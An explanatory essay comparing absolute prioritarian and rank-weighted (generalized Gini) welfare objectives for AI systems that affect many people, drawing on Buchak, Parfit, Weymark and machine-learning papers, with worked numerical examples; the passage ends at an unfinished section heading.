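# Rank-weighted and absolute prioritarian welfare objectives for AI systems

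## What does it mean to give an AI system a distributional goal?

A welfare objective is a rule that takes a list of numbers, one for how well off each person is, and returns a single score for a system to maximise. Economists and moral philosophers have long studied such rules as ways of ranking policies and states of society. They bear on artificial intelligence whenever a single system's policy affects many people at once, as when a model allocates hospital appointments or a recommender picks what millions of people see. Different versions of the policy will benefit different people. A distributional goal is a welfare objective that takes into account who receives the gains as well as how large they are in total. Two families of objective favour the worse off. An absolute prioritarian objective gives more weight to a gain the lower the recipient's own level of well-being, whereas a rank-weighted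 objective gives it more weight the lower the recipient's place in the ordering from worst off to best off.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two meanings of "AI alignment" that are often conflated. A system is directly aligned if its goals match those of its operator, and socially aligned if they match the goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it has sharply raised political polarisation, and leaves it running. The model does what he wanted, so it fails only at social alignment. Their benchmark for social alignment is a function from welfare economics that scores each choice by the well-being of everyone concerned. They think this ideal is unattainable in practice, but it makes the question of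 whether a system is socially aligned precise.

A developer who maximises a plain average of people's utilities takes a position on distribution, even without intending to. Suppose a small change in policy raises or lowers each person's utility a little. The score then changes by the sum of those gains and losses, each multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with that person's utility (the partial derivative of the objective with respect to her utility). The ratio between two people's rates is an exchange rate, which determines how many points of loss for one person a point of gain for the other will justify. Any smooth score has such exchange rates, whatever the reason for choosing it, and a plain average sets them all at one to one. The weight each person gets also depends on the unit of averaging. If the developer averages over sessions instead of people, someone who opens the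 service fifty times a week counts for fifty times as much as someone who opens it once.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers a population of different types of people who all use one algorithm, and sets out two goals for it. The first is to maximise the sum of the types' expected utilities, each weighted by that type's share of the population. The second, "uplift", requires that every type do better with the algorithm than without it. These goals can conflict. Suppose an algorithm gives 95% of people one extra point of utility each and takes ten points from each of the other 5%. The weighted sum rises by 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so the first goal favours deployment, but uplift rules it out. Uplift protects the minority, but it is a pass-or-fail test, so it gives no guidance when every available policy leaves somebody worse off. Objectives that give priority to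 the worse off are meant for that situation, since they weigh the minority's loss against other people's gains without making it a veto.

Utility here means a number for how good an outcome is for one person. Clicks, ratings and the outputs of models trained on people's choices are not utilities in this sense, though engineers often use them as stand-ins. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an approach based on preferences, often under the name of "reward" or "utility", dominates the theory and practice of alignment, and lists combining different people's preferences among its unsolved difficulties. The objectives below require that both levels and gains of utility be comparable between people. Each person's utility should also already include any effect that other people's fortunes have on that person's life. In *Relative Priority*, the philosopher Lara Buchak gives the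 case of someone whom others' greater wealth leaves powerless. If that makes the person's life go worse, their utility is already lower, and the objective should not subtract the harm a second time.

### Three formulas and one example

Take a fixed population of n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and suppose that the outcome of each policy is certain. The utilitarian objective is the plain sum:

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

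An absolute prioritarian objective first passes each utility through a function v, the transform, and then adds up the results:

P = v(u₁) + v(u₂) + … + v(uₙ)

The transform is strictly increasing, so more utility is always better, and strictly concave, so its graph bends over and each further point adds less than the one before. A rank-weighted objective leaves the utilities as they are, sorts them from lowest to highest, and multiplies each by a weight for its position:

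W = λ₁u₍₁₎ + λ₂u₍₂₎ + … + λₙu₍ₙ₎

Here u₍₁₎ is the utility of the worst-off person, u₍ₙ₎ that of the best-off, and the weights are positive and shrink from λ₁ to λₙ. Economists call this formula the generalized Gini welfare function. Buchak calls it rank-weighted utilitarianism, and she calls the ethical view she builds on it relative prioritarianism.

Buchak's running example has three people and two outcomes. In D1, Ann has 200, Bob 100 and Cecil 300. In D2, each has 200. Both outcomes total 600 points, so the utilitarian objective ranks them equally. For the absolute objective, she chooses a transform with v(100) = 100, v(200) = 190 and v(300) = 250. For the rank-weighted objective, she gives the worst-off third of the population a weight of 5/9, the middle third 3/9 and the best-off third 1/9. She derives these weights from an importance function, which gives the total weight of the best-off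 fraction of any given size.

| Objective | Score of D1 | Score of D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 200 + 100 + 300 = 600 | 200 + 200 + 200 = 600 |
| Absolute prioritarian | 190 + 100 + 250 = 540 | 190 + 190 + 190 = 570 |
| Rank-weighted | (5/9)100 + (3/9)200 + (1/9)300 ≈ 156 | 200 |

D2 scores higher than D1 in both of the lower rows, but for different reasons. Moving from D1 to D2 takes 100 points from Cecil and gives 100 to Bob. On the absolute objective, Bob's rise from 100 to 200 is worth 90 and Cecil's drop from 300 to 200 costs 60, so the net gain is 30. On the rank-weighted objective, the gain and the loss both count as 100 points before weighting, but Bob's lower rank gives his points five times the weight of Cecil's, so the net gain is 4/9 of 100, or about 44.

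The raw scores are on different scales, so we can't compare 570 with 200 to learn which objective is more averse to inequality. A better method is to find the level that, if all three people had it, would be exactly as good as D1. That level is 200 on the utilitarian objective and about 156 with Buchak's rank weights. With her transform, it is the level whose transformed value is 180, which must lie between 183 and 189 because the transform is concave. In this example, equality is therefore worth a sacrifice of up to about 44 points per person on the rank-weighted objective and at most 17 on the absolute one. This gap depends on the numbers she chose, and either family can be made more or less averse to inequality.

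The families differ in the information that determines a person's weight. If Bob stays at 100 while Ann and Cecil both drop to 50, another point for Bob is worth the same as before under the absolute objective, because his own level has not changed. Under the rank-weighted objective, the weight on his next point falls from 5/9 to 1/9, because he has moved from the bottom of the ordering to the top.

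Both ideas already appear in machine learning research, sometimes under other names. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposed that an AI system average a function of each person's utility rather than the utility itself, as a reply to John Rawls's objection to average utilitarianism. It likened the effect to progressive taxation, a comparison that fits only if the function is concave. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists several welfare functions, including the geometric mean of utilities. When all utilities are positive, this ranks outcomes exactly as an absolute prioritarian sum with a logarithmic transform does. The list also includes a sum in which the i-th lowest utility gets the weight αⁱ, with α between 0 and 1. The paper classifies this sum as "leximin", the rule of helping the worst-off person first and considering the next only to break ties,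 but for any fixed α it is a rank-weighted objective. At α = 1/2, for example, the worst-off person counts for twice as much as the second-worst-off and four times as much as the third. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalized Gini function to combine users' utilities, and notes that economists first devised it to measure income inequality.

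### Parfit's priority view

Some philosophers and economists had already discussed the absolute version, but Derek Parfit's 1991 Lindley Lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995), started the debate about it. The lecture opens with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability, and can move to a suburb where the first would flourish or to a city where the second could get special treatment. Parfit supposes that in the city the healthy child would be at 20 and the other at 10, and in the suburb they would be at 25 and 9. The total is 30 in the city and 34 in the suburb, so a utilitarian would choose the suburb. Nagel thought there was still a case for the city, because helping the worse-off child is more urgent even though that child would gain less.

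Parfit assumes that each unit in these figures is a roughly equal benefit to whoever gets it, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Units of money are different because a given sum usually benefits the poor more, and a utilitarian can favour the poor for that reason alone. Parfit's Priority View makes a further claim about benefits of equal size: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He wrote that utility has diminishing marginal moral importance, just as resources have diminishing marginal utility.

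Parfit also held that benefits to the badly off matter more because of the absolute level those people are at, not because they are worse off than others. People at high altitude find it harder to breathe, and in one sense that is because they are higher up than other people, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A rank-weighted objective departs from Parfit here. Buchak agrees with him that inequality is not bad in itself, but rejects the claim that only absolute levels count.

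Neither family of objectives always favours the move to the city. An absolute objective favours it only if v(10) − v(9) exceeds v(25) − v(20). Many familiar transforms, including the square root and the logarithm, are not concave enough to meet this condition and so favour the suburb, while v(u) = −1/u slightly favours the city. A rank-weighted objective favours the city only if the worse-off child's weight is more than five times the other's. This fits Buchak's description of relative prioritarianism in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, where a smaller benefit to the worse off sometimes, but not always, outweighs a larger one to the better off. Parfit said much the same of his own view, and left the amount of priority to judgement.

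### The axioms that tell the objectives apart

Choosing between formulas by how they rank outcomes in individual cases is slow, so economists and philosophers usually compare them by axioms, which are general conditions that a ranking of outcomes may or may not meet. All the rankings discussed here satisfy two. Anonymity requires that swapping people's positions make no difference to how good an outcome is, so Ann 200, Bob 100, Cecil 300 is exactly as good as Ann 100, Bob 300, Cecil 200. Rank-weighted rankings satisfy this because each weight is attached to a position, not to a particular person. Strong Pareto requires that an outcome be better if it is better for someone and worse for no one, so raising Bob from 100 to 101 without changing the others is an improvement.

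Three further axioms distinguish the competing theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) illustrates each with a numerical example involving four people. The Pigou-Dalton principle holds that moving a fixed amount of utility from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them. Moving three points from the first person in (10, 2, 25, 5) to the second gives (7, 5, 25, 5), which is better according to the principle. Utilitarianism violates the principle because it ranks the two distributions equally, since both sum to 42.

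Separability holds that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on how well off the unaffected people are. Suppose that (5, 5, 5, 5) ranks above (10, 3, 5, 5). The third and fourth people are at 5 in both outcomes, so if they are raised to 80 and 30 in both, (5, 5, 80, 30) must still rank above (10, 3, 80, 30). Any absolute objective satisfies this requirement because the terms for the third and fourth people are the same in both outcomes and cancel. Rank weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off, violate it. Under these weights, the first pair scores 50 against 47, which favours equality, but the second scores 175 against 182, which reverses the order. The person at 10 has a weight of 1 in the first comparison, where he is the best off, and 3 in the second, where two people are richer than he is, so his gain counts for three times as much.

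Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better when everyone's utility in it shifts by a small enough amount. Leximin violates continuity. It ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100) because the worst-off people tie at 1 and the next-worst-off person has 9 instead of 7. Subtracting a millionth of a point from everyone in the first outcome reverses the ranking, because its worst-off person then has less than 1.

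The encyclopedia's verdicts on the four rankings are these:

| Ranking | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute prioritarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-weighted (generalized Gini) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |

A general result explains why only one row has three yeses. Here, a ranking counts as welfarist if it satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto and treats two outcomes as equally good whenever everyone is equally well off in both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any welfarist ranking that also satisfies Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity must be absolute prioritarian. Roughly, separability and continuity together mean that the ranking can be represented by a sum with one term per person, and anonymity means that every term uses the same function. Strong Pareto makes that function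 increasing and Pigou-Dalton makes it strictly concave, so it meets the definition of a transform. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), a paper on automated decisions, uses the additive part of this result to connect its family of fairness measures to the welfare functions of economics.

Continuity is hard to give up in a system that works from noisy estimates, because without it an imperceptible error could reverse a decision. The theorem implies that a designer who keeps continuity, and who wants equal-sized transfers to the worse off to count as improvements, must either accept a transform or let unaffected people influence the ranking. Rank weighting is the simplest rule that does the latter, but it would be an odd choice unless something were wrong with transforms.

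### Three complaints about the transform

Buchak collects three objections to transforms, which she doesn't claim as her own, and one concerns the zero point. The effect of a transform depends on a person's absolute level of utility, so applying it requires knowing that level, not just comparing the sizes of gains and losses. Buchak doubts both that a meaningful zero exists and that anyone could find it.

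A transform may also be impossible to distinguish from a different scale of utility. Suppose everyone agrees that two moderately happy lives are better than one very happy and one unhappy life. The step from unhappy to moderately happy may be a bigger benefit than the step from moderately to very happy, in which case a utilitarian agrees too. Or the two steps may be equal benefits, with the first mattering more morally. The ranking of outcomes alone cannot settle which is true, because treating v(u) rather than u as the utility turns any absolute prioritarian sum into a utilitarian one. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that well-being has to be measured independently of the moral ranking, and that the two objectives differ relative to any such measure. That answer is sound, but it depends entirely on having such a measure.

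The last complaint arises when a decision affects only one person. If Ann is alone in the world, raising her well-being from 100 to 200 is by definition as good for her as raising it from 200 to 300. Yet under the absolute objective, someone who cares only about Ann's good has a stronger reason to help her with the first increase. Under uncertainty, the objective can even favour an option that gives Ann lower expected utility, though nobody else's interests are at stake to justify it.

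Buchak argues that rank-weighted objectives avoid all three objections, because they use each person's utility unaltered in the sum and always give a person considered alone a weight of one.

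## How does a rank-weighted objective score an outcome?

Whether that argument holds depends on how the objective computes a score. It sorts the utilities, multiplies each by the weight for its position, and adds the results. Tied utilities can go in any order. For three people Buchak uses the weights 5, 3 and 1, which give D1 (Bob 100, Ann 200, Cecil 300) a score of 500 + 600 + 300 = 1,400. D2, where everyone has 200, scores 1,800. Dividing the weights by 9 makes them sum to one, which puts the scores in the same units as utility and gives the 156 and 200 in the earlier table.

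### The importance function

Buchak derives the weights from a function that works for a population of any size. The importance function I(p) gives the total weight of the best-off fraction p of the population. It rises from 0 to 1 and is convex, so as the best-off group gets smaller, its importance shrinks faster than its size. The weights in her example fit I(p) = p². The best-off third has importance 1/9, the best-off two-thirds 4/9, and everyone together 1. The weight of a slice of the population is the importance of everyone at least as well off as that slice minus the importance of everyone better off. The middle third gets 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9, and the bottom third gets 1 − 4/9 = 5/9.

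The score can also come from weighting successive advantages instead of whole lives. In D1 all three people have at least 100 points. Ann and Cecil have 100 more than Bob, and Cecil has another 100 on top of that. Give each layer the importance of the group that enjoys it:

1 × 100 + (4/9) × 100 + (1/9) × 100 ≈ 156

The two methods agree because they group the same products differently. Everyone's first 100 points have a total weight of 5/9 + 3/9 + 1/9 = 1. The second layer has Ann's and Cecil's weights, which add up to 4/9, and the third has only Cecil's. Buchak illustrates the layered version with a society whose top tenth lives ten years longer than everyone else. If a year of life is worth one point, those extra years add one point to the plain average. Under I(p) = p², they add 0.1² × 10 = 0.1 points.

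Do and Usunier (2022) use a third grouping in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, a paper on recommender systems. They add up utilities from the lowest, which for D1 gives running totals of 100, 300 and 600, and multiply each total by the drop from its weight to the next, with the last weight dropping to zero. The drops are 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and the result is again about 156. Economists call the list of running totals a generalized Lorenz curve. This version shows when the choice of weights matters. D2's running totals are 200, 400 and 600, never below D1's, so every set of falling weights ranks D2 higher. In Nagel's case of the two children, the totals are 10 and 30 for the city and 9 and 34 for the suburb. The city is ahead on the first total and the suburb on the second, so the ranking depends on how steeply the weights fall.

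### Where the Gini weights come from

With n people and I(p) = p², the k-th best-off person gets a weight of (k/n)² − ((k − 1)/n)², which simplifies to (2k − 1)/n². With four people, the weights from best off to worst off are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16.

With these weights, the rank-weighted score equals the average, over many random draws of two people, of the lower of their two utilities, where the same person can be drawn twice. This is because the chance that both draws fall in the best-off fraction p is p². D1 has nine equally likely pairs. Bob's 100 is the lower utility in five of them, Ann's 200 in three and Cecil's 300 in one.

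The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. The score is therefore the mean utility minus half the average gap. The Gini index, the standard measure of income inequality, is half the average gap divided by the mean, which gives

score = mean × (1 − Gini index)

In D1 the gaps over all nine pairs sum to 800, so the average gap is about 88.9 and half of it is about 44.4. Dividing that half by the mean of 200 gives a Gini index of 2/9. Multiplying the mean by one minus the index gives 200 × 7/9 ≈ 156.

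Minimising the Gini index alone would be a bad goal, because cutting everyone down to 10 points brings it to zero. Do and Usunier point out that the index is normalised by total utility, so minimising it can make some people worse off and nobody better off. The product of the two factors avoids this problem. If Cecil rises from 300 to 390 points, the Gini index goes up from 0.22 to 0.28, but the score still increases by 10 points because his weight is positive.

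Do and Usunier's formula for the index uses weights that fall in equal steps. For three people the weights are in the ratio 3:2:1, but the exact ratio is 5:3:1. On D1 the formula would give an index of −1/9, which is impossible for positive utilities. The error doesn't affect the rankings in their application, where the utilities are the exposure that items receive, because total exposure is constant. Doubling the weights 3, 2, 1 and subtracting one from each gives 5, 3, 1, so both sets of weights rank outcomes with the same total identically. The rankings can differ when the total varies, as it normally does for human well-being.

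### The lowest score over all assignments

There is a way to define the objective without sorting. Try every possible assignment of the weights to the people, compute the weighted sum for each, and keep the lowest. Three people have six assignments, and for D1 they give these results:

| Ann (200) | Bob (100) | Cecil (300) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 156 |
| 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 178 |
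| 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 178 |
| 5/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 222 |
| 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 222 |
| 3/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 244 |

The weighted sum is lowest when the largest weight goes to the lowest utility, the second-largest to the second-lowest, and so on. Whenever a better-off person holds a larger weight than a worse-off one, swapping the two weights lowers the sum by the difference in weights times the difference in utilities. The rank-weighted score therefore equals the minimum sum over all ways of assigning the weights to people. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) uses this equivalence to show that the objective is concave and piecewise linear. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) defines the objective as this minimum.

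The score is concave, so averaging two lists of utilities person by person gives a list that scores at least as high as the average of their two scores. The averaged list's score is its sum under whichever assignment of weights makes that sum lowest. Under the same assignment, each original list's sum is at least its own score, and the averaged list's sum is the average of those two sums. For example, suppose a scheduler can serve only one of two users in any hour, and the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. Always serving the same user gives that user a utility of 1 and the other 0, for a score of 1/4. Alternating gives each user 1/2 and scores 1/2. Siddique and colleagues make the related point that a policy that chooses at random can be fairer than any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation.

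The objective is piecewise linear because, while people's ranking stays the same, a single assignment of weights gives the minimum and the score is a weighted sum with fixed weights. The weights change only when one person overtakes another, and the slope jumps at the point where the two are tied.

Because the score is a concave function of the utilities, a list of utilities that no small change can improve is the best one overall, provided the achievable lists form a convex set. The same is not guaranteed when optimising the parameters of a neural network, because utilities are rarely a concave function of those. Sorting the utilities finds the right assignment of weights to people without checking every possible assignment, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten people. When the utilities are themselves unknowns in a larger problem, Tu and colleagues use a linear program with one variable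 for each weight and one for each person. For every pairing of a weight with a person, their two variables must sum to no more than the weight times the person's utility. The score is the largest possible sum of all the variables. Ten people need 20 variables and 100 constraints.

### Utilitarianism and maximin as limits

If all the weights are equal, the objective is the plain average, and D1 scores 200. If the lowest position takes all the weight, the objective is maximin, which judges an outcome only by its worst-off person, and D1 scores 100. The Gini weights fall between these extremes. The importance function is the straight line I(p) = p in the utilitarian limit, where all weights are equal. Buchak describes the function in the maximin limit as one for the whole population and zero for any smaller group.

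Each limit violates a principle that the rules between them satisfy. Equal weights violate the Pigou-Dalton principle, as noted earlier, and maximin violates strong Pareto because the score stays at 100 when Cecil gains and nobody loses. Siddique and colleagues therefore require the weights to be positive and strictly decreasing.

They also list two variants close to maximin. One gives the worst-off person nearly all the weight and everyone else the same tiny weight, so when two outcomes are equally good for the worst off, the total of the others decides. In the other, each weight is vastly larger than the next, which approaches leximin. The two variants can rank outcomes differently. Between the earlier outcomes (1, 9, 12, 15) and (1, 7, 50, 100), the first variant prefers the second outcome because the other three people have 157 points in total instead of 36. Leximin prefers the first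 outcome. No fixed set of weights matches leximin in every case. Even if the worst-off person's weight is a thousand times the next, a large enough gain for someone better off will outweigh a one-point loss for the worst off.

### Weymark's family and Yager's operator

John Weymark (1981) introduced this family of welfare functions in *Generalized gini inequality indices* and gave it an axiomatic basis. The family allows any weights that fall from the bottom of the distribution to the top, including the odd-number weights of the ordinary Gini index. Later economists derived the same formula from other sets of axioms. *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion* (Sakamoto 2021) credits one such result, from 1988, to Ebert. Ebert's result uses anonymity, strong Pareto, Pigou-Dalton and continuity, and replaces full separability with a weaker condition, rank-separability. It also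 assumes that the ranking of outcomes stays the same if everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive number or raised by the same amount.

Under rank-separability, if two outcomes have the same utility at some rank, that utility's value should not affect which outcome is better, provided that it stays at that rank. With weights 5, 3 and 1, the outcome (1, 4, 9) scores 26 and (2, 4, 7) scores 29. If the middle person has 6 instead of 4 in both, the second outcome still scores higher by 3. But if that person has 20 in both, and so is at the top, the first outcome scores higher, 52 to 51. This reversal violates full separability but not rank-separability, because the person has changed rank.

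Engineers reached the same formula from a different problem. *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* (Yager, 1988) combines several criteria into one decision score. An "and" rule requires an option to meet every criterion, while an "or" rule accepts an option that meets any one of them. Yager's ordered weighted average includes both rules and those in between. It sorts an option's scores and weights each by its rank. Putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the "and" rule, and putting it all on the highest gives the "or" rule. When the scores belong to people instead of criteria, the "and" rule becomes maximin and the "or" rule counts only the best-off person.

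Yager's family is therefore wider than Weymark's, and an objective can be an ordered weighted average without being fair. As Do and Usunier note, the generalized Gini functions are the ordered weighted averages whose weights never increase from the lowest score to the highest, and that condition also makes them concave. An engineer who borrows the operator has to check the sort order, because sorting from highest to lowest with the same falling weights gives priority to the best off.

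### What the ranks ignore

For two people, I(p) = p² gives a weight of 3/4 to the worse-off person and 1/4 to the better-off one. The same weights apply to two equal-sized groups in a population of a million, if everyone within a group has the same welfare. As long as the order stays the same, one unit of welfare for the worse-off person counts as much as three for the better-off one, whether the gap between them is 1 unit or 1,000.

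Under a logarithmic transform, by contrast, the exchange rate is the ratio of the two people's utilities. A point for someone at 100 is worth 1.01 points for someone at 101, and 11 points for someone at 1,100. Rank weights for two people don't capture the view that helping the worse off is more urgent the further behind they are.

The rank-weighted score falls linearly as gaps grow. With two people, it equals the mean minus a quarter of the gap. This makes it far more sensitive to small inequalities than a smooth transform is. Suppose one person has 199 and the other 201, so the mean is 200 and the gap is 2. Closing that gap would justify losing up to half a point per person under the rank-weighted objective, but only about 0.0025 under the logarithmic one. If the gap is 200 with the same mean, the figures are 50 and about 27.

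### All or nothing

Suppose two people have utilities of 100 and 300, and a system can raise the worse-off person's utility, but the better-off person loses r units for each unit the worse-off person gains. Each unit gained changes the rank-weighted score by 3/4 − r/4. If r is below 3, each unit raises the score, and the transfer continues until the two are equal. If r is above 3, even the first unit lowers the score. If r is exactly 3, every transfer up to equality gives the same score.

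The weights swap past equality, because the person who was ahead is now behind. Each further unit would then be worth 1/4 − 3r/4, which is negative when r is above 1/3. Stopping at equality is therefore best for any r between 1/3 and 3, including wasteful transfers with r between 1 and 3. The table gives the two utilities that maximize each objective.

| Cost r | Rank weights 3/4 and 1/4 | Logarithmic transform |
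|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 and 200 | 200 and 200 |
| 1.5 | 180 and 180 | 150 and 225 |
| 2 | 167 and 167 | 125 and 250 |
| 2.5 | 157 and 157 | 110 and 275 |
| 2.9 | 151 and 151 | 102 and 295 |
| 3.1 | 100 and 300 | 100 and 300 |

Both objectives stop transferring at r = 3, because the starting levels happen to be in a ratio of one to three. As r rises from 1 to 3, the logarithmic objective transfers gradually less, leaving the better-off person with r times as much as the other. Any smooth, strictly concave transform gives a partial transfer over some range of r. It gives full equality only when r is exactly 1, because at equality a unit counts the same for either person, so any waste makes the last unit not worth moving.

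This behaviour makes a rank-weighted optimiser sensitive to small errors in its estimate of r. As r rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the utility it chooses for the better-off person jumps from 151 to 300, although at r = 2.9 the two options' scores differ by only 1.3 points (151.3 against 150). An error of a few per cent in r can therefore halve someone's utility while barely changing the score.

The kink also causes problems for optimisation and measurement. At r = 2, the score rises by 0.25 per unit just before equality and falls by 1.25 per unit just after it. The slope never passes through zero, so an optimiser that moves in fixed steps along the slope will keep overshooting the best point. Errors in measured utility also bias the score downward near equality. If two people are both at 100 and each measurement is independently off by 10 in either direction with equal probability, the average score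 is 97.5. The missing 2.5 points are a penalty for inequality that does not exist, which a plain average would not impose.

The jumps soften when each further unit of help takes more from the better-off person than the last, or when the population is larger. In the first case, the transfer stops when r reaches 3, which may be well short of equality. How often this happens depends on the system. For example, a scheduler that can divide its time between two policies can reach every outcome on the straight line between them, and the best choice on that line is either an end or the point where the two people are equally well off. To see the effect of a larger population, consider D1's three people with r = 4. Taking from Cecil to help Bob raises the score until Cecil comes down to Ann's 200 and Bob reaches 125. Beyond that point, Cecil would be in the middle position, with a weight of 3 instead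 of 1, and the transfer would no longer raise the score, even though Ann has no part in it. If many people are spread closely along the scale, the weights change in small steps and the outcome looks much smoother, but two large, uniform groups still behave like two people.

A policy is Lorenz-efficient if no other policy at least matches all of its running totals and exceeds one of them. Do and Usunier prove that every such policy maximises some rank-weighted objective, whereas the sums of power functions they use for comparison cannot in general reach them all. This result is less useful on a straight trade-off. The outcome (125, 250) in the table is Lorenz-efficient, but it maximises a rank-weighted objective only when the weights are in a ratio of exactly 2 to 1, and with those weights every transfer from none to full equality ties with it. A designer who wants that specific outcome therefore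 can't single it out by adjusting the weights, but can do so with the logarithmic transform.

Sakamoto studies a hybrid that applies a concave transform to each utility and then weights the results by rank, so that it responds to both relative inequality and poverty. With a logarithm and weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the optimiser in this example would choose full equality up to r = 3, then transfer gradually less, reaching 131 and 175 at r = 4, and transfer nothing only from r = 9. The hybrid keeps the kink at equality and removes the jump to no transfer, but the transform again requires knowing people's absolute levels.

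## Why might relative position matter more than absolute level?

A designer who accepts the drawbacks of rank weights needs a reason to think that a person's place in the ordering matters. Buchak gives two. She argues from a view about how the good of a society depends on the good of its members, and she also derives the weights from the choices of someone who doesn't know which member of the society they will be.

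### Value and weight

Buchak begins *Relative Priority* with ordinary cases of judging a whole by its parts. Two engineers can agree on the strength of every link in a chain but disagree about the chain because they give the links different weights. One averages the links, and the other goes by the weakest. Members of an Olympic committee might all average a gymnast's scores from four events but disagree about how to value each performance, and in particular whether its score should reflect difficulty as well as execution.

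An absolute prioritarian gives everyone the same weight but adjusts the value of each life, so under Buchak's transform a life at 200 adds 190 to the total. A relative prioritarian leaves the value at 200 and adjusts its weight according to how other people fare. Buchak compares this to a long-jump competition that scores each athlete by two-thirds of her best distance plus one-third of her second best. If her two best jumps are 8 and 7.5 metres, the 8-metre jump gets a weight of two-thirds. If she also jumps 8.5 metres, the weight of the 8-metre jump falls to one-third, although its distance hasn't changed.

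The example shows that rank can affect weight without affecting value. It doesn't show that the worst off should get the most weight. In the long jump the best attempt gets the most, because an athlete's best distance reflects her ability better than her average does. Buchak claims that the goodness of a society has a similar conceptual link to the lives of its worse-off members, and that this link is stronger than the one to the better off. She adds that "overall" does not mean "on average", so utilitarians have to argue for equal weights just as she has to argue for unequal ones.

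That last point is fair, but it leaves neither side with the stronger case. A chain depends on its weakest link because every link carries the whole load, but there is no equally obvious reason why a society's goodness should depend on its poorest members. The argument expresses what some readers already believe about how to judge societies, but others will want a further reason, which the argument from ignorance is meant to supply.

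### Levelling down and the penalty for inequality

Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself faces the levelling-down objection, which Parfit raised in his lecture. If Ann and Cecil, at 200 and 300, both fall to Bob's 100, nobody gains but the inequality disappears, so on this view the change is an improvement in one respect. Egalitarians can reply that the change is still worse overall. Their critics answer that a change that benefits no one isn't better in any respect.

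A rank-weighted objective never recommends levelling down, because every weight is positive. In this case, levelling down lowers the score from 156 to 100. Whether the outcome is still better in some respect remains disputed. Buchak says it isn't, because only individual lives have value, and people's relative positions only determine how those values combine. The preference for less spread is a by-product. If two chains have the same average strength, the one with more even links has a stronger weakest link, and an engineer can prefer it for that reason without caring about evenness.

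The layered version of the formula supports her because it depends only on the fraction of people who reach each level of utility. When Ann and Cecil fall to 100, the fraction at 150 or above drops from two-thirds to zero, and the fraction doesn't rise at any level, so no term in the sum improves.

But the same score can be written as average utility minus a penalty for inequality. Levelling down cuts that penalty from about 44 points to zero, so one term of the formula does improve, as the levelling-down objection requires. A critic may say that if two formulas rank every outcome identically, there is no real difference between weighting by rank and disliking inequality.

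Buchak replies that this sort of rewriting is too easy, because it also works for absolute prioritarianism. With her transform, the penalty for D1 is between 11 and 17 points, yet few people conclude that absolute prioritarians value equality for its own sake. She also thinks that a moral theory consists of reasons as well as rankings, and that "inequality is bad" needs different arguments from "the worse off count for more". Some philosophers define egalitarianism as a preference for less spread combined with a violation of separability. She accepts that rank weighting is egalitarian by that definition, but denies that it implies any concern with inequality in itself. The philosopher Iwao Hirose, whom Buchak cites, had already described inequality as a possible feature of how things are added up rather than one of the things added.

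Her reply works as a defence of the theory's coherence, but a system that maximises the score will choose the same policies on either reading. The reading may matter to a designer considering changes to the formula, because someone who believes inequality is bad in itself has a reason to try a penalty that grows faster as gaps widen, and a relative prioritarian doesn't.

### Hunger and pain

Someone who is constantly hungry or in excruciating pain seems to have a special claim to help, however well or badly off other people are. This is the strongest intuition in favour of absolute priority. Rank weights don't capture it, because they are the same for a population in agony as for a contented one.

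Buchak answers by distinguishing the help a person receives from how much it benefits him. A daily sandwich does far more for a starving man than for one who eats well, and every theory counts that difference. A fair test of absolute priority therefore has to keep the benefit the same size. Suppose the same man has enough to eat, but also a low-paid job and a minor ailment. A change that did him as much good as the daily sandwich did when he was starving would have to be very large, perhaps curing the ailment and drastically raising his pay. Buchak finds it hard to believe that the sandwich matters more morally than a change that is equally good for him. If the starving man and the underpaid man are different people competing for help, she agrees that the starving man has priority, because he is worse off.

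She also borrows Larry Temkin's argument that a typical poor person in the United States is well off by historical standards, so if that person's situation moves us, it must be because of how they fare compared with others around them.

The sandwich argument explains much of the intuition, since much of the urgency of hunger comes from how much food helps. But it relies on matching benefits across very different lives, and people who can't do that confidently may keep their original view. It also doesn't address cases where several people are desperate at once. Suppose three patients in severe pain are at 8, 9 and 10, on a scale where a contented life is at 200. With rank weights of 5, 3 and 1, a point for the patient at 10 counts for a fifth as much as a point for the patient at 8. With a logarithmic transform, it counts for four-fifths as much. Anyone who thinks agony is urgent in itself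 will find the first figure hard to accept, because all three patients are in nearly the same state. Buchak allows that an unconvinced reader could combine rank weights with a transform.

### Choosing for a stranger

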